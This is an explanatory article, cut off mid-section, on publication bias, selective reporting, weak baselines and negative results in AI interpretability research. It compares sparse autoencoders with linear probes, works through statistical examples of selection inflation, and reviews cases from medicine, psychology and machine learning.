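# Publication Bias and Negative Results in Interpretability Research

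## Interpretability methods and how their usefulness is tested

Interpretability researchers build tools for reading, and sometimes changing, the internal states of neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The field exists because engineers design only the process that trains a network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers almost never understand the mechanisms this process produces. Better tools might let them spot dangerous behaviour early or predict what a model will do in untested situations.

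Researchers can't easily judge from published papers alone how well existing interpretability tools work. Publication bias is the tendency for a study's result to affect whether the study is published, and a negative result (a finding that a method did not do what people hoped or claimed) may be harder to publish than a success. The question of how well the tools work became pressing in March 2025, when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders, a tool that much of the field had focused on, did worse than linear probes, which are far simpler.

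### Probes, autoencoders and steering

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model used in many of these experiments, has 2,304 activations per token at each layer. Researchers can record all of them, but they are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (2023) describes a single unit in a small model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

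A linear probe starts from a concept the researcher already has in mind, say harmful intent. The researcher collects some prompts that have the property and some that lack it, records the activations for each, and fits one weight per activation so that the weighted sum comes out high for the harmful prompts and low for the rest:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The x's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. If the score passes a threshold, the probe flags the prompt. A prompt has many tokens, so whoever builds the probe has to decide whether to use only the last token or average over all of them. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers because they measure the model without altering it. Probes also need little extra computation, because the model computes its activations anyway.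 Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google DeepMind now uses more elaborate probes in its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were supposed to lift that restriction. They rest on a conjecture, the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents many more concepts than it has activations, each concept being a direction in the space of activations, with only a few present at any one moment. An SAE is a small separate network that tries to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few such directions. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic version in three lines:

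h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The top line is the encoder. It multiplies the activations x by a table of weights, adds constants, and applies ReLU, which sets every negative result to zero. The result, h, is much longer than x. It commonly has 32 entries for every activation, or 73,728 entries for Gemma-2-2B. Each entry is called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept. The decoder, on the next line, has one direction per latent. It scales each direction by how active its latent is and adds them up to produce x̂, an attempted copy of x.

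Training then adjusts all the weights to make the loss small. The reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², is the squared distance between the copy and the original. The sparsity penalty, ‖h‖₁, is the sum of the latents' activity, so every active latent adds to the loss, and λ sets how much. Training uses no labels. Afterwards, a person or another language model names the latents by reading the texts on which a latent is most active and writing a description.

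Researchers can also steer a model by changing its activations while it runs, for instance by turning up one latent. They then observe how the output changes. Anthropic turned up the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of its chatbot called "Golden Gate Claude", which kept returning to the bridge in its answers.

### A worked example

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks for probes. One task is to tell whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". For the sentence "They carried the piano into the living room", the model they used, Gemma-2-9B, computes a few thousand activations for the last token. The SAE turns these into about 131,000 latents, of which only about 114 are active on an average token. Candidates for this sentence include a latent described as mentions of living rooms or parlours and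 another described as locations within a house, such as the basement or the kitchen.

There are now two ways to build a detector. The first uses the activity of the living-room latent alone as the score. The second fits a linear probe to all the activations, without using the SAE.

The usual measure for comparing them is the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. If two living-room sentences score 9 and 4, and two other sentences score 5 and 1, then three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1. On the living-room task, the single latent reached 0.999 and the probe on all activations reached 1.000, which is practically a tie. On a harder task, picking out basketball players from a list of athletes'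 names, the best single latent reached 0.943 and the full probe 0.995. Although both scores are high, the latent misordered about 57 pairs in every thousand, compared with five for the probe.

Such figures are meaningful only if they come from examples that played no part in building the detector. Researchers therefore fit the weights on a training set and make the remaining choices, such as which latent to use or how many, on a validation set. They use the test set only at the end. If they tried a hundred detectors on the test set and kept the best, its high score might be due to luck. Kantamneni and colleagues designed their comparison to avoid this problem.

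Even a clean test set usually comes from the same source as the training set, so it can miss failures that appear only on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which differ in kind from the training data. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the living-room prompts into French, the latent's AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.64. It was not active on the French phrase at all, so it had tracked some English words rather than the type of room its label suggested. Smith and colleagues distinguish three things a detector can pick up from its training data. Noise is a quirk of the particular training examples and does not carry over to the test set. A spurious correlation holds throughout the original source, including the test set, but fails on OOD data. True signal holds on both the test set and OOD data. A latent that separated human from ChatGPT writing with an AUC of 0.82 seems to have relied on a spurious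 correlation, because it was active mainly on punctuation and the machine-written samples more often ended in a full stop.

AUC measures how well a detector ranks examples but ignores where the threshold is set, so a detector with a high AUC can still classify examples poorly. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and on an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful.

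### The missing answer key

Anyone can check a probe's answers on the living-room task by looking for the phrase in the sentence. But this check doesn't show what the model does with the text, and a successful probe shows only that the information can be extracted. Probes can succeed even on an untrained network, which presumably nobody would credit with a concept of the digit seven. When Alain and Bengio attached probes to an image classifier with random weights, the probes' error on handwritten digits fell from 8% to 2% through successive layers.

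People would like to make the stronger claim that SAE latents are the concepts the model really uses. Checking this would require a list of those concepts, which does not exist because no one programmed the concepts in. A list of human concepts is not a safe substitute. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a method researchers recognised only after reverse-engineering the network. Smith and colleagues are not sure that a definitive set of "true concepts" exists. Researchers instead rely on proxy metrics, persuasive examples, and downstream tasks with a baseline.

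A proxy metric is a convenient score that stands in for usefulness. The standard one for SAEs is how closely the SAE's copy matches the original activations at a given level of sparsity. It is automatic and takes little compute, so Karvonen and colleagues could run many such scores on more than 200 SAEs. A bad score is informative because it shows that the SAE has lost something in the activations. A good score is much less informative. As they observe, an SAE with unlimited latents could in theory copy everything perfectly with one latent active at a time, but it would then be a lookup table that explains nothing.

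Researchers can check whether this matters in practice by using artificial data, where the true directions are known, as benchmarks such as *SynthSAEBench* (2026) do. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations by combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions at a time, with some directions common and most rare. They then trained SAEs of four designs, each with 3,200 latents. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, while the fourth recovered 43%. The proxy, explained variation, was therefore about the same for SAEs that differed roughly fivefold in how many true directions they recovered.

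Synthetic activations built to fit the superposition hypothesis may not resemble real ones, but the same team also found that, on real models, SAEs with parts held at or near random values scored close to fully trained ones. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model's knowledge.

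Proxy metrics can also be noisy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the metrics in SAEBench and advised against using two of them, partly because at some settings their scores got worse the longer an SAE trained. Chanin also trained four close variants of one SAE design three times each, from different random starting points. On several metrics, a different variant scored best in each of the three runs. A researcher who runs such a comparison only once can't tell whether the top variant won by chance.

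In 2024 Anthropic presented the Golden Gate Bridge latent, which was active on mentions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. This is evidence that an SAE can find something more abstract than a string of letters, and steering showed that the latent also affects what the model writes. But even a persuasive example can't establish how typical it is, or whether its name fits. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that researchers name latents after the texts on which they are most active, although the bridge is irrelevant most of the time this latent is active. A label can also omit what a latent detects well. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that picked out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

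The large number of latents makes the problem worse, because among 131,000 a few will match almost any pattern by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) stresses that reading through the most striking ones gives no estimate of how many of the finds are false.

The third kind of evidence is performance on downstream tasks, meaning tasks whose success can be defined without mentioning interpretability, such as detecting harmful requests. These tests need a baseline, the simpler or standard method that the new one has to compete with. For example, the basketball latent's 0.943 seems excellent on its own but is lower than the baseline's 0.995. Of the three kinds of evidence, this is the hardest to fake and bears most directly on whether anyone should use the tool.

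Testing a method against baselines still has limits. A method may win because the researchers put far less effort into the baseline, and it may win or lose because of the task they happened to choose. The result also does little to settle whether an SAE's latents match true concepts, since a probe with plenty of labelled examples could beat even an SAE whose latents were all correct. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that their own probing tasks are another proxy. Smith and colleagues admit that they found it unexpectedly hard to decide how much any single success or failure should change their views.

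The natural remedy is to look at many tests together. With the full list of attempts, a reader could count how often SAEs beat a good baseline, on what sort of task and by how much. But the literature contains only the attempts that researchers wrote up, and a team that tries a tool on ten tasks can write up just the two that worked. If researchers report only their successful tests, a reader can't tell from the literature how often the tool works.

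## What publication bias is and how it inflates results

The most careful definitions of publication bias come from medicine, where doctors rely on reviews that pool all the trials of a treatment, and a missing trial can distort the pooled result. *Addressing reporting biases* (Sterne, Egger and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a finding's chance of being published depending on what the finding is and its direction. A laboratory that publishes nine in ten of its studies therefore has publication bias if it always drops the one that failed, whereas publishing a random half would leave a smaller but unbiased record.

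Robert Rosenthal named these dropped studies the "file drawer" in a 1979 article. He imagined the worst case, in which journals contain the 5% of studies that succeeded by chance and file drawers contain the other 95%.

Publication bias doesn't require dishonesty. In 1980, researchers found that heart-attack patients given a drug for irregular heartbeat died more often, but they thought the finding was due to chance and did not publish it. Sterne and colleagues point out that the data would have helped others detect the danger of this class of drugs sooner. Delayed publication can do similar damage. Two studies of clinical trials found that positive results came out two to three years before null or negative ones, so the early literature makes a treatment look better than the full literature eventually does.

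### Neighbouring problems

Several other faults also make a method look better than it is, and each needs a different cure.

Selective reporting within a study, or outcome reporting bias, occurs when a published paper leaves out some results because of how they turned out. For example, a team might test an SAE on ten tasks and report only the two that worked. If the team publishes nothing because all ten tests failed, that is the file drawer problem instead. Readers can sometimes detect selective reporting, such as when a paper describes a test without giving its result, but they have no such clue when the whole paper is missing.

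Hand-picked examples are a related worry. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) criticises a tendency in the field to rest arguments on a few convincing examples or visualisations. Each example may be accurate, but readers can't tell how typical it is, as with the Golden Gate Bridge latent.

Weak baselines can inflate results even when every result is published. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, use the term for a comparison that underestimates what the competing method can do. For example, a team that spent a month tuning its SAE and an afternoon on the probe could publish every test it ran and still mislead people. Correcting this would require someone to build a better probe.

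Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to judge that evidence more leniently. A researcher who expects an SAE to outperform other methods may look for bugs only when it doesn't. This can happen even in a study that reports every result, but it can also contribute to publication bias. Sterne and colleagues cite experiments in which peer reviewers judged test manuscripts more favourably when the results agreed with the reviewers' own views.

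### From the example to the press account

Selection by outcome can start long before anyone decides whether to write a paper. An SAE may have tens of thousands of latents, and a paper can show perhaps a dozen. Researchers often find good ones using automated scores, where one language model describes each latent and another tests how well the description predicts when the latent is active. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested how stable these scores are by repeating the scoring with different random draws of example texts. On three of the four scores, the ten best latents from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another no more reliably than two random sets would. A paper that shows its ten top-scoring latents may therefore be showing latents that scored well by chance. The average over all latents stayed fairly stable, so reporting it would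 not reveal the problem.

An outsider probably couldn't detect this kind of selection afterwards. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines explanations of what change to an input would have changed a model's decision, such as a higher income on a loan application. It concludes that even under strong assumptions about transparency, hand-picked explanations can look the same as ordinary variation. Rerunning the stated procedure can't show which alternatives the researchers saw and left out.

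Researchers can also select among runs, meaning repetitions of an experiment with different random choices, data samples or settings. Chanin's three rounds of SAE training made such selection possible, because a different variant often performed best each time. It is also possible in searches for circuits, which are small parts of a network that researchers identify as responsible for some behaviour, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its noun. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated a standard circuit search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. They compared the circuits in pairs, dividing the number of connections the two circuits shared by the number found in at least one of them. The average over their models and tasks was 0.56, where 1 would mean identical circuits.

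The settings of the search mattered even more in some cases. On a task about comparing years, two versions of the search found circuits that shared under 9% of their connections but reproduced the model's answers about equally well, with error rates of 0.20 and 0.19. A researcher could easily have justified choosing the circuit with the neater story. The evidence covers only three simple language tasks and one family of search methods, so circuits for other behaviours may vary less.

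Researchers can also choose which tasks to evaluate on. Sharkey and colleagues observe that evaluations on tasks that researchers did not hand-pick remain relatively uncommon in interpretability. Similarly, a team could report whichever score favoured its own design. When van der Ben and colleagues compared two SAE designs on a small model, one design had a small-to-medium advantage on one score and practically none on another.

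Strictly speaking, publication bias affects whether a whole paper is published, but selection continues after publication. According to Sterne and colleagues, positive results are more likely to be cited. McGreivy and Hakim found three articles that reported a comparison with a strong baseline in the results or an appendix but quoted a comparison with a weaker one in the abstract. Anyone who reads only the abstract, as a journalist might, sees the more flattering number. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024) warn in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* that inflated results can lead to sensational press stories and premature use of the technology. People who know SAEs only from Golden Gate Claude have seen just one vivid example of a latent.

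### A calculation with invented numbers

This example uses invented numbers to show how much selection can inflate a result. Suppose researchers test whether an SAE beats a linear probe, and the SAE's true advantage in AUC is 0. Each test has a standard error of 0.02, so chance typically moves the measured advantage up or down by about that much. The measurements follow a bell curve, and researchers publish only advantages above 0.02.

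A measurement then has to land more than one standard error above the truth to get into print. About 16% do. Their average follows from a standard formula for a bell curve with its lower part cut off, which Saidi and colleagues also use:

average published result = μ + σ × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), with z = (γ − μ) / σ

Here μ is the true advantage, σ the standard error and γ the threshold for publication. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve to the left of z. In the example z is 1, so the average published advantage is

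0 + 0.02 × 0.242 / 0.159 ≈ 0.03

The literature credits a useless method with an advantage of 0.03, although every paper in it reports its own measurement honestly.

A stricter threshold would let fewer tests pass but inflate the average published advantage more. If researchers published only advantages above 0.04, about 2% of tests would pass, and their average advantage would be 0.047. Larger tests reduce the inflation. With about four times as many test examples, the standard error falls to 0.01. Under the original threshold, only about 2% of tests would then pass, and the average published advantage would fall to 0.024.

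The calculation so far assumes that each team makes one attempt. If each team makes five independent runs and keeps the best, the chance that a useless method passes rises from 16% to 58%. Selecting among tasks has just as strong an effect. A team that tried a useless method once on each of 113 tasks, the number Kantamneni and colleagues assembled, could expect about 18 successes to choose from.

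If a working method has a true advantage of 0.03, it passes the 0.02 threshold in about 69% of tests, compared with 16% for a useless one. Each success is therefore about 4.4 times as likely if the method works. Three successes in three tests multiply the odds that it works by about 83, calculated from unrounded figures. A working method fails 31% of the time and a useless one 84% of the time, so each failure divides the odds by about 2.7.

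| Tests run | Successes, all published | Failures, all unpublished | Odds that the full record gives for "it works" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 83 to 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 30 to 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 11 to 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 to 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 0.55 to 1 |

With eight tests, the evidence is slightly against the method. But a reader sees the same three papers in every row and can't tell which row they came from. The size of the published advantages helps only a little, because they would average 0.03 for the useless method and 0.04 for the working one, and three noisy measurements can't reliably separate those. Even the 83 to 1 in the top row overstates the evidence, because it assumes independent tests, and three tests of one SAE on similar data are partly correlated.

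### Measured cases in other fields

Evidence for publication bias is strongest where someone outside the research community kept a full list of studies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews drugs before they go on sale, had records of 74 antidepressant trials. Sterne and colleagues recount a comparison of these records with the journals, which found that 31% of the trials had never been published. Of the published trials, 94% were positive, compared with 51% of all the trials in the FDA's records. Pooling only the published data made the drugs' effects look 11% to 69% larger than they did in the FDA's reviews.

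Most fields have no such list, so researchers count positive results in print instead. These counts are indirect evidence, because a high share of positive results could also mean that scientists test mostly true ideas. To make the count more informative, Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared ordinary papers with registered reports, for which a journal reviews the study plan and decides on publication before any results exist. They looked at the first hypothesis in all 71 registered reports they found in psychology, as of November 2018, and in a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

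The 96% success rate is hard to believe even by itself, because nearly every hypothesis would have to be true and nearly every study would have to be large enough to detect the effect. Scheel and colleagues call it plausible that registered reports reduce publication bias, false positives from flexible analysis, or both, but their comparison can't separate the two. Psychologists may also choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt, which would lower the format's success rate too.

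Other comparisons found smaller gaps. *Preregistration in practice* (2023) compares the study by Scheel and colleagues with two that also counted preregistered studies, in which researchers record their plans in advance but don't necessarily have a journal's promise to publish. One of the two found 64% positive results in preregistered papers and 79% in the rest, and the other found 48% and 66%. All three gaps are in the same direction, but the 52-point gap that Scheel and colleagues found looks like the upper end of the range.

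McGreivy and Hakim studied machine learning for fluid simulation, a field that resembles interpretability research more closely. Engineers and physicists simulate fluids by solving partial differential equations, and they have spent decades refining the standard solvers. Machine-learning researchers now train neural networks to produce approximate solutions faster. McGreivy and Hakim searched for every article, up to April 2023, that compared the speed of such a network with that of a standard solver on a fluid-related equation, and found 82. The network was faster in 76 articles and slower in 4, and the other 2 reported similar or mixed performance.

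They then checked whether the 76 articles that reported beating a standard solver had made a fair comparison. A fair comparison holds either accuracy or running time equal, because a standard solver also becomes much faster when its user accepts a less accurate answer. It also uses a solver that is efficient for the equation being solved. Sixty of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one of these rules, two were doubtful, and 14 followed both. Those 14 tended to report smaller gains.

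McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers, and the solver beat the network in seven. One network with a reported speed advantage of up to 1,000 times was ten times slower than the stronger solver. Another was still faster, but its advantage fell from about 1,000-fold to sevenfold. These reruns are more persuasive than the 79% figure, which rests partly on the two reviewers' judgement of what counts as an efficient solver.

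McGreivy and Hakim also looked for unreported negative results. In a random sample of articles from the wider field, 232 abstracts mentioned positive or negative results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative results. As a stronger test, they examined 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, a technique that specialists know to be slower than standard solvers on this kind of problem. Only 5 of the 60 (8%) reported relative speed in the abstract, and 7 (12%) reported it anywhere. Of the 76 articles in which a network outperformed a standard solver, 61 (80%) reported the speed comparison in the abstract.

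Part of that contrast comes from how they built the two groups. An article could enter the winning group only if it compared speeds, and the other group had no such condition. Some researchers who use physics-informed networks may also care more about other applications, where speed matters less. Still, 53 of 60 articles left out a comparison that a prospective user would want to see. McGreivy and Hakim describe their findings on reporting as evidence rather than proof.

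Saidi and colleagues tried to correct for this inflation mathematically. In research that uses machine learning to recognise brain disorders, they started from the fact that studies with fewer people tend to report higher accuracy. A properly trained classifier should do better with more data, or at least no worse. Publication bias can explain this pattern, because chance affects the results of small studies more. If only high accuracies are published, the published small studies are the luckiest ones. Small studies also suffer more from overfitting, for instance when researchers keep adjusting a classifier until it fits the quirks of one test set.

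Their model of a study's accuracy, before anyone decides whether to publish it, is

accuracy = A + αnᵝ + w

where n is the number of examples and A is the accuracy that the field would approach with unlimited data. α and β are negative, so accuracy climbs towards A as n grows. The last term, w, is a random error. Its average, ζ/√n, represents overfitting, and its spread, c/√n, represents chance. A team publishes only if its accuracy exceeds a threshold, which is lower for larger studies. Saidi and colleagues then use the formula for a cut-off bell curve to calculate what the published accuracies should look like, and search for the values of A, α, β, ζ and c that best match the real ones.

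The method closely recovered the true curve in simulations, where the researchers knew it. The true curve is unknown for real disorders, so they compared their estimates of A with accuracies from large individual studies, which should suffer less from both problems. All three rows below concern classifiers that use brain scans.

| Disorder | Estimated limit A (95% interval) | Accuracy in a large study | Sample size of that study |
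|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.88 (0.84 to 0.96) | 0.91 | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.73 (0.70 to 0.81) | 0.80 | 1,100 |
| Autism | 0.87 (0.80 to 0.93) | 0.75 | 1,026 |

The Alzheimer's result fits well. The schizophrenia study only just falls inside a wide interval, and the autism study falls below its interval. Saidi and colleagues suggest that a better model might raise the autism figure. Their correction may also have removed too little of the optimism from the autism literature, and we can't tell which explanation is right from this comparison without knowing the right answer. Their work makes a good case that selection and overfitting can together produce the observed pattern, but it gives much less reason to trust any particular corrected number.

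### How far these cases apply to interpretability

The percentages from psychology don't apply to interpretability. Interpretability papers often present a tool or describe a mechanism without testing a hypothesis fixed in advance, so there may be no comparable success rate to count. But when almost every paper in a literature reports a success, there is reason for suspicion in either field.

The work on fluid equations is the closest parallel, because there too the researchers who develop a new machine-learning method also compare it with an older one themselves. Applied to interpretability, the fairness rules mean that the linear probe should get the same labelled examples as the SAE and a similar amount of tuning. But the 79% figure is not an estimate of how often interpretability papers use weak baselines. McGreivy and Hakim attribute some of the unfair comparisons to machine-learning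 researchers' lack of expertise in numerical solvers, which are hard to choose and tune. A linear probe is much easier to build, so interpretability researchers have less excuse for a bad one and perhaps produce fewer.

The formula that Saidi and colleagues use applies to any field that publishes only results above a threshold. Their correction is harder to apply to interpretability because it needs many studies that measure the same thing at different sample sizes, and interpretability papers differ in model, task and score. Without such a correction, readers have to judge each result by its own standard error, which many interpretability papers leave out. According to Méloux and colleagues, researchers seldom publish circuits with any estimate of uncertainty.

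Even when a paper reports a standard error, it may understate the uncertainty. A standard error that reflects only the choice of test examples leaves out the variation between training runs that Chanin found and the variation between draws of text that van der Ben and colleagues found. On one of their scores, the random draw of text accounted for 59% of the variance in a small model's results, while the design of the SAE accounted for less than 7%.

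Readers need the standard error to judge whether selective reporting could explain an advantage of 0.03 AUC. If the standard error is 0.02, a useless method would do at least that well in about one test in fifteen, so a handful of unreported attempts would be enough to produce the result. If the standard error is 0.003, no plausible number of unreported attempts would be enough.

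## Kinds of negative result, with a published case of each

The calculation with invented numbers treated every failure as a test in which the SAE didn't beat the probe by enough. Real failures take other forms too, and they differ in how much they reveal about a method and how likely outsiders are to hear of them. The last column below gives rough expectations, not counts.

| What happened | What it can establish | Public trace |
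|---|---|---|
| The method loses to a baseline | People with this task should use the baseline | A paper or blog post, if the team writes up the comparison |
| The method gives equally good-looking output where there is nothing to find | Output of that quality is not evidence of a discovery | Often a paper, because the demonstration is a discovery in itself |
| The result does not replicate | The original claim is wrong, or narrower than it seemed | A paper, if anyone tries to replicate the result |
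| The test shows no detectable effect | Any effect is probably smaller than the test could detect | Perhaps a sentence in a paper about something else |
| The team abandons the project without a finding | Very little about the method | Almost none |

One study can contain several of these.

### Losing to a baseline

The best-known case is Google DeepMind's finding that SAEs did worse than linear probes. Such a result is useful to practitioners, but only for the task the researchers tested. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the existing negative results concern acting on known concepts, whereas SAEs are especially good at discovering unknown ones.

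The distinction is fair, and it limits what we can conclude when an SAE does worse than a probe. But the distinction isn't evidence that SAEs are good at discovery. Testing that claim requires a separate baseline, such as a language model that reads the same texts and proposes concepts.

### Good-looking output where there is nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis picked out spots in the salmon's brain that appeared to predict the emotional content of the pictures. It had tested many spots without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case in which researchers run a full analysis on a system known to contain no relevant mechanism and still get an explanation.

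A saliency map highlights the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, that supposedly mattered most to a model's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested these maps by replacing a network's weights with random numbers, which wipes out everything the network learned. The maps could still look plausible afterwards, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts. If a network that recognises nothing yields a map that neatly outlines a dog, then a neat outline is poor evidence of how a trained network recognises dogs.

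Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to SAEs. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters and made several randomised versions of each. In one, they redrew every weight at random, preserving only the average and spread of each table of weights. In another, they did the same but kept the original embeddings, the table that gives each token its starting list of numbers. They also used Pythia models saved before any training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so a repeated token got a different input each time.

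They then trained SAEs on every version and calculated automated interpretability scores for 100 latents from each SAE. The scores for trained and randomised networks were much closer to each other than to those for the control.

The explanation may be that text has plenty of structure before any network processes it. Latents from the randomised networks tended to be active on only one or a few tokens. A latent that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe, and a network needs no training to give "Tuesday" its own distinctive activations. In the trained networks, latents in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. The randomised networks did not show this trend, a difference that the standard scores did not capture.

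The study now has a new title and a weaker claim. The 2025 text stated that the similarity held across model sizes and layers. The version accepted as a poster at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, is called *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. It reports similar scores "in many settings" and concludes that a high average score alone does not guarantee that an SAE has found something the model learned. The newer wording fits the evidence better because it limits the conclusion to the scores and leaves open what SAEs find in trained models.

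A randomised network isn't quite as empty as a dead salmon, since its activations still depend on the text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a test that allows for this. Researchers apply the same method to many randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of copies and k is the number on which the method does at least as well as on the trained network. If none of 100 copies does as well, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. A small p means that random weights would rarely produce such a good result.

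The test gave mixed results for probes. In BERT, an older Google language model, probes for whether a film review was positive beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. Probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model passed clearly in the final layers, even though the randomised copies had kept the original embeddings. A probe that fails may still be reading real information, but the test found no sign that training had added to what was already in the input.

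Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE rather than the language model. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they did the same with the encoder's weights, which largely determine which texts activate each latent. In the third, they trained the decoder's directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

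Besides the close scores on interpretability and targeted edits, the baselines accounted for 79% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when a few latents were used to detect known concepts. An SAE can therefore score nearly as well as a fully trained one with much of its learning blocked, so a high score doesn't establish that the learning succeeded. These results don't prove that trained SAEs learn nothing, because the baselines could still learn. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, which is enough for it to point substantially towards whatever training favours.

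The same paper's tests on artificial data come closer to showing that SAEs themselves fail, because the true directions are known. Even in the easiest version, where every direction was equally common, three of the four SAE designs recovered almost nothing while accounting for about 67% of the variation. One of them, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. In the harder version, which mixed common and rare directions, TopK recovered 43%, and all four designs found mainly the most common directions.

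Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict cap on the number of latents that can be active on each input. This exception means that the worst failures belong to particular designs, so the finding that SAEs recover less than a tenth of the true directions does not apply to all SAEs.

### Results that do not replicate

Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given a line of verse about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the model ended the next line with "rabbit". Researchers examined the model with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that spans several layers. They found latents for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When they suppressed these latents and turned up one for "green", the ending changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. In a separate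 test on 25 poems, injecting a planned word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

Outsiders can't repeat this experiment exactly because the model and the transcoder are proprietary. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried the same kind of intervention on four small open models with open transcoders, in seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. Jacopin splits Anthropic's result into three claims: the intervention works at only one position, that position is the line break, and the model represents the planned word there.

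Only the claim about a single position carried over. In all seven combinations, a graph of the intervention's effect at each position had one spike, like Anthropic's. But the spike came at or next to the end of the prompt, where the model was about to produce the rhyming word. Pushing the model towards "around" at that point can work without the model having planned the rhyme. Even there, the intervention changed the text in only two of the seven combinations. Jacopin concludes that the study reproduced the shape of Anthropic's graph but not the mechanism behind it.

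In a follow-up, Jacopin ended the prompt at the line break, so the model had to write the whole line, and injected a word there. In one combination, the injected word opened the line in 703 of 720 samples. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", starts with the injected word and keeps the poem's original rhyme.

The number of lines whose last word rhymed with "around" rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, which could be mistaken for a partial success, but some of those lines had only repeated the injected word. When Jacopin excluded lines in which "around" appeared before the final word, the count was 20 without the intervention and 4 with it. Jacopin chose this stricter count after seeing the data, which would normally be a reason for suspicion, but none of the study's six ways of counting supports the claim that the intervention redirected the rhyme.

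None of this refutes Anthropic's claim about Claude. By Jacopin's estimate, Claude 3.5 Haiku is two to three orders of magnitude larger than the open models, and other researchers have found that planning strengthens with size. The two studies also chose their latents differently. Anthropic traced backwards from a finished line to the latents that had contributed to it, whereas Jacopin looked for latents that push the model towards a given word, which could miss a plan stored in another form. In an earlier version of the paper, Jacopin concluded that the small models improvise their rhymes. After criticism from reviewers, Jacopin now claims only that the study did not recover a plan.

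The other replication had more success with the original experiments. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated Anthropic's work on the Golden Gate Bridge latent and similar latents, using Meta's open model Llama 3.1 and publicly available SAEs. They found a latent labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" that was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and more active when sentences were more relevant to coffee. When they turned it up, the model's stated favourite drink changed from a margarita to coffee.

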